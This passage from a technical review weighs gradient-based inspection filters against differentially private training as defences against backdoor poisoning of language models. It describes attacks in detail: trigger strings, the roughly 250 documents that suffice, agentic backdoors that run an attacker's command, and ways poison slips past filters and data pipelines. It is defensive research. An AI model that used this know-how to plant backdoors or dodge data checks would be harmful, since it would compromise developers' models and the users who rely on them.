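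The program sets the threshold automatically. It smooths the scores of the whole dataset into a curve, finds the peaks nearest 0 and 1, and puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, it sets the threshold to 0.7. The program then deletes every example that scores above the threshold, and training starts on the rest.

### What GradSentry caught and what it deleted by mistake

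Zhao and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, WebQA, FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. The triggers in their four attacks were rare strings such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D film, several words placed in different parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the text in the style of the Bible. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from about 50% to 99.5%. With GradSentry, it was 0% and recall was 100% in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. The results were the same whether training updated all the model's weights or only a small set of added ones.

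F1 was close to 100% on three datasets but only about 70% on WebQA. Writing P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). With R = 1, this becomes

P = F1/(2 − F1)

The table shows the result of this formula for each dataset, assuming that the poisoned examples replaced a tenth of the clean ones. Each range covers the results for all four attacks.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | F1 | Precision | Clean examples deleted |
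|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,061 | 340 | 69.7–73.4% | 54–58% | 246–295 |
| FreebaseQA | 4,500 | 500 | 99.8–99.9% | 99.6–99.8% | 1–2 |
| CoQA | 4,500 | 500 | 99.6–99.7% | 99.2–99.4% | 3–4 |
| NQ | 4,500 | 500 | 97.4–97.7% | about 95% | 24–27 |

On WebQA, more than 40% of the deleted examples were clean, and the filter removed 8% to 10% of all the clean data. The model's accuracy was still no more than 1.7 percentage points below the undefended model's. However, the filter deletes the examples whose gradients are most spread out, rather than a random sample. If some legitimate kind of question usually has such gradients, the filter may delete most questions of that kind, whereas a cap would only limit their influence.

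A developer may also run the filter on data that nobody has poisoned. In tests on such data, GradSentry deleted about 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. GraCeFul, which always deletes a cluster, deleted nearly half of WebQA.

GradSentry's results also support the claim that inspection can withstand very large attacks. Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry's recall stayed at 100%. When more than half the data was poisoned, its average F1 was 98.8%, while CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less.

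Although the triggers differed, all four attacks taught the model to append the same invitation to click a malicious link. The formula for G suggests that GradSentry would detect this text because it lengthens short answers. G is a sum of T terms, so it has at most T nonzero singular values, and H cannot exceed ln T/ln 16. If the loss counts only the answer's tokens, as is common in this kind of training, a three-token answer can score at most 0.40, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to reach 0.7. Answers to factual questions are often short, and the invitation adds about a dozen tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

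GradSentry may therefore be detecting the extra text as much as the backdoor. In Khilar's attack, the trigger changes the answer from "Lima" to "Quito". A poisoned answer that short could not reach the default threshold, and none of the 16 combinations included an attack of this kind.

### Harmful examples without a trigger

Gradients can also reveal harmful examples that have neither a trigger nor a fixed response. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for training chatbots, with those of known unsafe responses. Processing the dataset took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They deleted the 20% of examples that best matched the unsafe responses and trained three small models on the rest.

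An automated attack that adds a carefully chosen string to harmful requests succeeded 47.7% of the time against a Qwen model trained on the full dataset, and 37% of the time after filtering. When a language model judged the examples by their content instead, and the same share was deleted, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. The models mostly kept their other abilities. Nobody had planted the harmful examples in Tulu 3, so this did not test filtering against an attacker who corrupts the training data.

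Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate insecure code from closely matched secure code. Training on the insecure code makes models behave badly in unrelated conversations. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected from chance.

### When corrupted examples are rare

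In most of these experiments a tenth of the data was poisoned, but about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. Suppose a pretraining set has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches all 250 while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It flags about 100,000 clean documents, so only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take about 1,700 hours.

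The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one clean document in 400,000 for half the documents it flags to be poisoned. Zhao and colleagues' tests cannot establish a rate that low, because each used at most 5,000 clean examples. Even if a detector made no mistakes on 4,500 clean examples, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,500.

A supporter of inspection could reply that all the flagged documents can be deleted without anyone reading them. This would remove 0.1% of the data, which matters little if the deleted documents are a fair sample of the whole. Smaller datasets are also easier to inspect. If 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, the same detector flags about 100 clean ones, and more than 70% of the flagged examples are poisoned.

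Rare poison also makes it harder to set the threshold. Among 100 million scores, 250 high ones would not form a visible second peak, so GradSentry would probably use its default of 0.7. On the four clean datasets, GradSentry deleted 2.8% of examples on average. At that rate, it would delete 2.8 million of the 100 million documents. The real number could be very different, because documents are much longer than answers to factual questions and Zhao and colleagues did not test pretraining data.

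### What a detector has to assume

Inspection only works if corrupted examples differ from clean ones in a way the detector measures. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a difference can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the data. If a small patch always appears with the label "dog", it predicts that label just as floppy ears do, and nothing in the data alone marks the patch as malicious. The paper's detector relies on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and its guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

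Some poisoned examples read like normal training material. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on such examples. Most configurations found none of them, and the best had an F1 of 0.378. An attacker who knows the detector can also design poison to evade it, and Zhao and colleagues tried only one such strategy.

The detector also needs a model with reliable gradients or internal states. GraCeFul and GradSentry compute gradients before fine-tuning begins. If earlier poisoning had already trained the model to predict the attacker's text, p_t would be close to y_t for those tokens, and they would add almost nothing to the gradient. Methods that examine the internal states of a network trained on the suspect data have the opposite problem, because they need the network to have learned the backdoor. In Tran and colleagues'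 main experiments, the filter missed the most poisoned images (57 of 250) in the run with the weakest backdoor. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle because its scores depend on the training data and the model.

Finally, the developer has to set a threshold without knowing which examples are poisoned. Chen and colleagues scored how well two clusters fit each class and suggested treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. One class of traffic signs scored 0.09, below that range, both with and without poison. GradSentry's best threshold on FreebaseQA was about 0.70 for some language models and 0.80 for others, so it adjusts its threshold to each dataset and model. Without labels, a developer cannot calculate recall or precision to check whether the threshold has caught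 the poison.

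## How many corrupted examples a bound has to withstand

Supporters of bounding and supporters of inspection disagree first about the number of corrupted examples. A bound weakens with each additional corrupted example, whereas a filter may find many similar examples more easily than a few. So the case for bounding depends on how many corrupted examples an attacker needs and how many a realistic bound can withstand.

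### Count or share

Most earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. If success depends on that share, large models are hard to poison, because 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

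The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text. Larger models were trained on more clean text, and the largest got more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers used a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

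No attack with 100 poisoned documents succeeded, but with 250 the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight model, so the share fell about 22-fold with little effect on the result. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

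Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. They suggest that a model has to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

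These results cover simple behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### A harder attack on agents

Hu and colleagues did test that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer through three stages of clean training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. One trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the target's computers. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

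The figure of about 92% for the largest model is the share of test prompts for which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 runs. The researchers used this measure because they reasoned that a real attacker gets many chances. The table gives this figure and the success rate of a single try for the more effective of the two kinds of poison they tested, at 0.1% of the pretraining text.

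| Model size | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success per try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed about 44% of the time. The measured rate was 10.5%, so a few prompts accounted for most of the successes.

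The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. At that rate, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, and never did so without it. This result comes from a single training run, which used the rare trigger. Another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to noise between runs. The ordinary trigger was far more effective than the rare one at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but nobody has measured how it performs at these lower rates.

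An agentic backdoor that survives later training seems to need far more poison than a gibberish backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the smallest successful attack by Souly and colleagues. But Hu and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus.

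The evidence on model size is also mixed. Poisoning success rose with size in the agent study and stayed level in the 250-document study. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that it fell with size. They poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, then trained them on clean instructions. After this training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

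### What VaultGemma's guarantee allows

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, is a useful test of what bounding can guarantee because it was trained with DP-SGD from the start. *VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Suppose a run without the attacker's text would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a certain bad behaviour. The general rule for groups implies that two corrupted sequences can raise that chance to at most 5.5%, and three to at most 40%. With four, the limit exceeds 100%, so the rule no longer restricts the chance at all. Limiting 250 corrupted sequences to a tenfold increase under the same rule requires an ε of (ln 10)/250, or about 0.009, which is more than 200 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

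The general rule makes the guarantee look much weaker than it is. With δ at about one in nine billion, ε has to cover even the extremely rare runs in which the noise exposes a sequence's influence. Those runs hardly matter to a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who guesses whether an example was in an image classifier's training data and wrongly says yes for 10% of absent examples. The full analysis shows that this attacker can recognise at most 61% of the examples that were present, whereas the limit implied by ε and δ alone is 99.95%.

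Gomez and colleagues recommend a measure called Gaussian differential privacy. It replaces ε and δ with one number, μ. Detecting one example's influence on the finished model is then at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has its mean at 0 or at μ. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, showed that many small privacy losses add up to approximately this form, much as the sum of many dice rolls approaches a normal distribution. For DP-SGD with T steps, a sampling probability q and a noise multiplier σ, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives

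μ ≈ q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that a bound of μ for one example becomes kμ for a group of k examples. Changing those k examples can then raise an outcome's probability from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

The following calculation is approximate, and VaultGemma's developers did not publish it. They trained the model for 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch. The dataset's 13 trillion tokens would make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each batch would include a given sequence with a probability of about one in 24,500. The formula then gives μ ≈ 0.047.

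| Corrupted sequences | Highest chance by the general rule | Approximate highest chance with μ = 0.047 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.16% |
| 4 | No limit | 0.18% |
| 16 | No limit | 1% |
| 50 | No limit | 23% |
| 100 | No limit | 94% |
| 250 | No limit | Practically 100% |

By this approximation, a tenfold increase takes about 16 corrupted sequences, whereas under the general rule two could be enough. Gomez and colleagues warn that the approximation tends to understate the privacy loss, so these figures are estimates rather than guarantees. They also depend on the total number of sequences. With only 9 billion, a tenfold increase would take about 12 corrupted ones. Ganesh's exact method for groups could replace the approximation. In its tests on smaller runs, ε grew almost in proportion to group size, while under the general rule it grew exponentially.

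Even with the better calculation, the bound gives no protection against 250 corrupted sequences, because their combined effect can far exceed the noise. Each sequence enters about four batches, so 250 of them enter a batch about 1,020 times in all. If every clipped gradient has length C and points the same way, the corrupted sequences together contribute 1,020C in that direction. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.61C at each step, but noise from different steps partly cancels, so its sum over 100,000 steps has a standard deviation of only about 194C. The corrupted sequences therefore contribute more than five times that standard deviation. Sixteen sequences would contribute only about 65C, which the noise could easily hide.

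By the same formula, raising σ from 0.61 to about 4.3 would keep 250 corrupted sequences from making the behaviour more than ten times as likely. That means adding seven times as much noise at every step, with the same batches and number of steps. Starting from a rarer behaviour would help less than adding noise. If a model trained without corrupted sequences had a one-in-a-million chance of showing the behaviour, about 130 corrupted sequences could still raise that chance to 90%.

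Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data has a similar problem with this many corrupted examples. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 500 votes, so it needs at least 500 models, each trained on at most a 500th of the text.

A real attack may need many more sequences, because poisoned text rarely produces gradients that all have full length and point in the same direction throughout training.

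### What counts as one change

The calculation so far treats 250 documents as 250 changes, but VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences, which its developers cut from the text after choosing the documents. Several short documents in one sequence count as a single change, though an attacker's documents would rarely end up together if they came from different places on the web. A long document counts more than once. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would touch between two and three sequences on average, and all 250 would touch about 660. Holding that many changes to a tenfold increase would take about 18 times VaultGemma's noise.

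Repeated documents raise the number further. VaultGemma's developers drew more heavily on some sources than on others, and a document could enter the training text up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit, so in the worst case 250 documents would become about 4,600 changed sequences. Developers can avoid this increase by removing duplicates after this sampling step or by treating all copies of a document as one unit. Near-duplicates are harder to group because grouping them requires a rule for when two texts count as the same, and an attacker can reword a text until the rule no longer matches it.

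If a program packs documents into sequences in order, inserting one document shifts the boundaries of all later sequences, so formally they all change. To avoid this, the developer can compare the poisoned run with one that has harmless text of the same length in the same place. But VaultGemma's accounting counts replacing a sequence with a blank as one change, so replacing it with different text counts as two.

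Some kinds of corruption affect so many examples at once that limiting the influence of each one doesn't help. If a developer has one language model write 50,000 training conversations and that model has a backdoor, all 50,000 could carry the same flaw. The limit would then have to cover everything from that source together, so that training without the source gives almost the same result. Hu and colleagues' recipe for the first stage after pretraining shows how demanding this is. Apart from safety data, it used 135,274 examples, and a single dataset supplied 43% of them. Nobody had corrupted that dataset, but a guarantee against its corruption would require the agent to learn hardly anything specific from almost half its examples.

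If one dishonest contractor labels 2% of 100,000 examples, the developer can reduce the damage by treating each contractor as a unit and limiting how much that contractor's labels can change the model. If the fault is in the program that processes every label, the corrupted unit is the whole dataset, so the developer has to check the program or compare its labels with labels from an independent source.

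### Protecting people instead of examples

Under user-level DP, two datasets count as neighbours if they differ by everything that one user contributed, whether that is one document or a thousand. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, using about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had two emails in the training set, but one had 5,049. A guarantee for single emails is therefore far weaker for that sender, and an attacker with as many emails in the set could change all 5,049.

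Chua and colleagues compared two methods. In the first, the developer keeps at most k emails from each sender and adds enough noise to protect any group of k emails. With k = 10, the most active sender loses 99.8% of their emails. In the second, the program draws a batch of senders instead of a batch of emails. It averages the gradients of several emails from each sender, clips that average to a length of at most C, then adds the noise. With n senders in the batch, no sender can contribute more than C/n to the batch's average gradient, however many emails they sent.

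If the bound applies to each user instead of each sequence, 250 poisoned documents from one account count as a single change. If VaultGemma's μ of 0.047 applied per user, an attacker with one account could raise the chance of a given outcome from 0.1% to at most about 0.12%.

Keeping μ that low would be much harder, because there are fewer users than documents. Enron's emails came from only about 18,000 senders, so a batch of a given size includes any one of them more often than it would include any one email, and hiding a sender takes more noise. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with at most ten emails per sender, perplexity on other emails was 19.5 without noise, 28.5 with ε = 8 and 35.2 with ε = 1. (Lower is better.)

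User-level DP also requires knowing who wrote what. Chua and colleagues' second dataset, of book summaries, lacked author names, so they made each book the privacy unit. *It's My Data Too* (2025) points out that an email can belong to several people, and that the same secret may occur in several emails. Web pages that allow comments from strangers raise the same problem. If a developer attributes everything on a page to its owner, an attacker who comments on 250 websites counts as 250 users.

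An attacker with 250 accounts counts as 250 users, so a per-user guarantee depends on how well the developer can link accounts that one person controls. Larger units, such as websites or organisations, are more expensive for an attacker to acquire in large numbers. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, recommends protecting users or larger units whenever possible. But the larger the units, the fewer there are, and the more noise is needed to hide each one.

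### Keeping the count low

A supporter of bounding can reply that the bound only has to withstand the poisoned documents that reach training, not every one that an attacker writes. Developers can limit how many get through, without having to recognise them, by removing duplicates, restricting how much text any one source may supply and favouring sources whose origin they know.

Graf and colleagues estimated how much such obstacles already help. They simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and tracked them through the preparation of pretraining text. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the later filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per attempt, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages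 into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible for one operator who controls many automated accounts.

Removing duplicate documents did not change this estimate. The program compared whole pages, and most of a page's text comes from its owner, so the same comment on two pages would not make them duplicates. Comparing paragraphs might catch repeated comments, though not reworded ones. Limiting the text from each website would not help much, because the attack spreads its comments over many sites.

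Other steps were more effective. Text placed through automated advertising never reached the training data, because the extraction program did not capture it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison that looked unnatural, such as the gibberish type, but about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose survived. Discarding all comment sections would keep out poison posted there, but it would also remove every legitimate discussion in them.

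If such measures made inclusion ten times less likely, an attacker would need almost two million attempts to place 250 pages. The same 190,000 attempts would place only about 25 pages, and a guarantee like VaultGemma's could keep their effect modest, provided that each page appeared in only one sequence. Bounding then depends on provenance much as inspection depends on a detector, because the developer has to judge whether two sources are really the same rather than whether a text is corrupt.

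Inspection also has to catch a smaller share of the corrupted examples when there are fewer of them. In the 250-document study, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have been enough. To get down to 100, the filter would have to remove 96% of 2,500 documents or 99.6% of 25,000. A developer can therefore use a filter to reduce the number of corrupted examples and a bound to limit the effect of those that remain.

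### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would repeat the 250-document experiment with ordinary training, with per-example clipping, and with both clipping and noise. Doubling the number of poisoned documents in each case until the backdoor takes hold would show how much protection each defence adds. Bounding would be valuable if clipping and noise raised the threshold from about 250 documents to tens of thousands, even though its proofs cover far fewer. A rise to only 500 would add little protection, because an attacker would need to write only twice as many documents.

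To complement the agent study, researchers need to train the same model separately on 100 billion and 400 billion tokens, with 2,500 poisoned documents each time. This would show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for behaviour that has to survive later training. If the share matters, an attacker needs more documents as the dataset grows, and a bound has to withstand more of them.

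Developers could also measure how many independent sources one attacker can control by posting harmless marked text through their own accounts and sites and checking how much of it reaches the training set. Anyone could then calculate whether a bound covers a realistic attack, using that number, the count of protected units, and the full privacy profile (a single ε and δ are not enough).

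## Whether bounded training resists attacks better than its proofs say

A proof has to cover every attack within its limits, including attacks nobody knows how to carry out. Supporters of bounding can argue that real poisoned examples are rarely as effective as the calculation for VaultGemma assumes. If so, clipping and noise might protect a model even when ε is too large, or the corrupted examples too numerous, for the guarantee to be useful.

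### How corrupted gradients differ

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They first compared the gradients of clean and corrupted examples on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one experiment they laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". In another they planted a backdoor by adding a white square to 1% of the pictures and labelling them all "coat".

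In both experiments the corrupted examples had longer gradients than the clean ones. The difference was larger when the network had already learned the clean data, because familiar examples produce short gradients. The gradients of the blended pictures also partly opposed those of the clean ones, with an average angle of more than 90 degrees between them. The backdoor examples stood out in the early rounds of retraining, but the difference faded as the network learned to respond to the white square. A cap can therefore slow the learning of a backdoor, but it restrains the corrupted examples less once the model has learned it.

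Hong and colleagues concluded that a general defence should limit the length of gradients and reduce differences in their direction. DP-SGD seemed suitable, since clipping limits length and noise blurs direction. They chose clipping caps and noise levels that kept the model accurate, regardless of the resulting ε. In some runs the noise multiplier σ was only 0.01, so one example could shift a batch's gradient sum by 100 times the standard deviation of the noise. Noise that small does not hide an example's influence, so any protection in those runs goes beyond what the proofs guarantee.

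### One corrupted example, then several

The main targeted attack in the study tries to make a model misclassify one chosen input. The attacker knows the model's weights and, when the developer retrains the model, adds a correctly labelled example altered too slightly for a person to notice. Hong and colleagues prepared up to 100 candidate examples for each target and counted a success if any one of them worked, which favours the attacker.

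With ordinary retraining, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of targets in Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, and on 50% in CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with DP-SGD, with accuracy lost given as a share of the undefended model's accuracy.

| Data and model | Success with clipping only | Accuracy lost | Success with clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
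| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 9.3% | Under 10% | 9.0% | Under 10% |
| FashionMNIST, small network | 1.3% | 4% | 0% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, image network | 21.0% | 48% | 21.2% | 15% |

Clipping alone accounts for most of the protection here. Comparing the runs with and without noise doesn't isolate the effect of noise, though, because the cap also differed on Purchase-100 and FashionMNIST. On Purchase-100, a cap of 4 with a little noise did about as well as a cap of 0.1 with none. The FashionMNIST run with noise used a σ of 0.8, which is enough for a usable guarantee against a single example, so its success is less surprising. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone cut the model's accuracy by almost half.

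Clipping protected much less against an attacker who could add several examples. On Purchase-100, the attack still succeeded on more than 94% of targets at every cap. Lowering the cap from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of examples the attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43, and lowering it further didn't help. Hong and colleagues attribute this weakness to several corrupted examples landing in the same batch.

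Noise stopped most or all of these attacks, but it also sharply reduced the models' accuracy. With a cap of 4 and a σ of 0.4, the success rate against logistic regression fell to 7.1%, and the attacks that still worked needed 27.5 examples on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. A small neural network with a σ of 1 resisted every attack but lost 61% of its accuracy. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while gradients shrink as the model learns, so the noise can swamp them late in training. Hong and colleagues suggest scaling the noise to the typical gradient length of the previous pass, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

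They also trained a model on clean Purchase-100 data with DP-SGD, then retrained it without DP-SGD on data that included the poison. The single-example attack succeeded on 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% for a model that had never used DP-SGD. An attacker with several examples still succeeded every time but needed 3.47 on average instead of 1.79. No DP theorem covers this case, because the poison arrived after the private training had ended, when training no longer limited each example's influence. The private training seems to have made the model harder to push into the attacker's intended mistake.

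### General damage

Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, using logistic regression to tell dresses from coats. Adding 40% of randomly mislabelled pictures lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8%, and capping gradients at 4 reduced that drop to 1.1%. Adding noise to the clipped gradients made the drop larger than clipping alone did. Because the attack did so little harm even without a defence, these results are weak evidence for any defence.

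A stronger attack, which Steinhardt and colleagues had designed to get past outlier filters, reduced the undefended model's accuracy by 17.8%. With a cap of 2, the reduction was 21.7%, and adding noise did not help. The 4,320 corrupted pictures were 3,970 copies of one coat picture and 350 copies of two dress pictures. The model learned to separate these groups of identical pictures before it adjusted to the clean data. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and removing duplicates would have reduced it to three pictures. But it shows that thousands of examples can dominate training while each stays within the cap.

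### Backdoors in text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, tried the same approach on text. Their three datasets were film reviews (IMDb), encyclopedia entries sorted by topic (DBpedia) and short factual questions sorted by type (TREC). They placed the trigger phrase "differential privacy" at the start of 25 to 500 training examples, always less than 0.5% of the data. They measured how much more often a model gave the attacker's answer with the trigger than without it.

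In six of nine combinations of dataset and model, clipping or noise reduced the attack's success rate below 5% while accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. For BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, lowering the cap on DBpedia from 0.0001 to 0.00001 cut the success rate from 99.4% to zero, while accuracy only fell from 99.3% to 99.2%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would therefore see almost no difference between the two caps, though only the lower one stops the attack. Lowering the cap until accuracy suffers would have worked on DBpedia but not on TREC, where a cap that reduced the success rate to 16% also reduced accuracy from about 96% to 62%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the trigger is harder to suppress in TREC because the questions are so short that it makes up a larger part of each one.

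They also combined caps and noise levels that each did little or nothing to stop the attack on TREC and DBpedia.

| Dataset | Attack success with clipping only | With noise only | With both | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% | 86.8% |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 99.2% |
| TREC | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% | 87.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that using both clipping and noise is better. On IMDb and DBpedia, however, noise alone, at a slightly higher level (σ of 0.01), did better than either combination in the table. The attack's success rate was 4.3% on IMDb and zero on DBpedia, at almost the same accuracy. In Hong and colleagues' results for one corrupted example, by contrast, clipping provided most of the protection. Which operation matters more seems to depend on the model and the attack, so a developer can't assume that either can be left out.

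A second set of attacks used triggers that Xu and colleagues had chosen with the help of a trained model. Against one network on DBpedia, a cap of 0.00001 had stopped the ordinary trigger, but the better-chosen trigger still worked 98.6% of the time at that cap and 76.8% of the time at a cap ten times lower. Only a cap 100 times lower than the first stopped it, even though nobody had designed the trigger to withstand clipping. If a modest improvement in the attack can require a much lower cap, tests with a standard trigger can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

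### Tests on larger language models

Few studies have directly tested DP-SGD against backdoors in larger language models. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report one such test on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion weights. It appears in their paper on *Amulet*, a software library for testing how defences affect risks they were not built for. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights to classify sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. To poison the data, they inserted the rare string "cf" at a random place in some of the 67,349 training examples and gave those examples the attacker's label. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

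| Corrupted examples | Ordinary training | DP-SGD with ε = 8 | DP-SGD with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

An attack using 67 corrupted examples almost always failed against DP-SGD, even though the proofs don't rule out success with far fewer. By the general rule, seven examples could be enough to raise a success rate from 0.1% to 90% when ε is 1, and one could be enough when ε is 8. The tighter Gaussian measure still allows the same rise with roughly 17 examples when ε is 1 and three when ε is 8, assuming δ is 0.00001 (μ is then about 0.27 and 1.7, respectively).

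DP-SGD still fails when there are enough corrupted examples. Without a defence, 67 were enough for near-certain success, and with DP-SGD the attacker needed between 673 and 3,367. The attacker therefore needed at least ten times as many examples, and possibly 50 times as many or more, since fewer than 67 might have been enough against ordinary training. Waheed and colleagues attribute the decline in protection to group privacy, which weakens as the number of corrupted examples grows.

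Tightening ε from 8 to 1 shrinks μ about sixfold, yet the success rates at the two settings stayed within five percentage points of each other at every attack size. If noise provided most of the protection, we would expect a larger difference. Clipping was used at both settings and may explain more of the protection, but Waheed and colleagues did not test clipping by itself.

They also tested ONION, an inspection method that deletes words a language model scores as out of place, on the same task. It removed the trigger from every test input, and the attack's success rate stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% whether there were six corrupted examples or 3,367. Inspection therefore worked against numbers of corrupted examples at which bounding had failed, though the trigger, a stray "cf" in an English sentence, is about as easy as any for such a method to catch.

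*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a different threat, in which the attacker tampers with the code that comes with a model so that the model memorises secrets from the user's data during fine-tuning. DP-SGD with ε = 4 reduced the attack's success to zero but also removed more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning. An attacker who controls the code could also detect DP-SGD and switch it off.

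Both tests involved fine-tuning, and neither attacker designed the training examples to survive clipping and noise. Waheed and colleagues also warn against generalising from any one result. They cite earlier research on smaller models in which private training made a model more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary training did, because private training and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same examples.

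### Attacks that fall short of the bound

Ma and colleagues, whose theorem limits how far poisoning can move a model toward an attacker's goal, also tested attacks on private learners. In one experiment, they trained a private logistic regression model with ε = 0.1 on 317 points in a plane. The attacker wanted the trained weights to be close to a chosen target. Half the squared distance between the weights and the target averaged 3.43 when the attacker altered 10 points and 1.20 when the attacker altered all 317.

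Under the theorem, an attacker who makes 317 changes can divide the original cost by at most e^31.7, or about 60 trillion. The best attack fell far short of that, even though the attacker controlled the entire training set. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose because it is based only on the definition of DP, not on how the particular learner works. They also suggest that their attack may not have been good enough.

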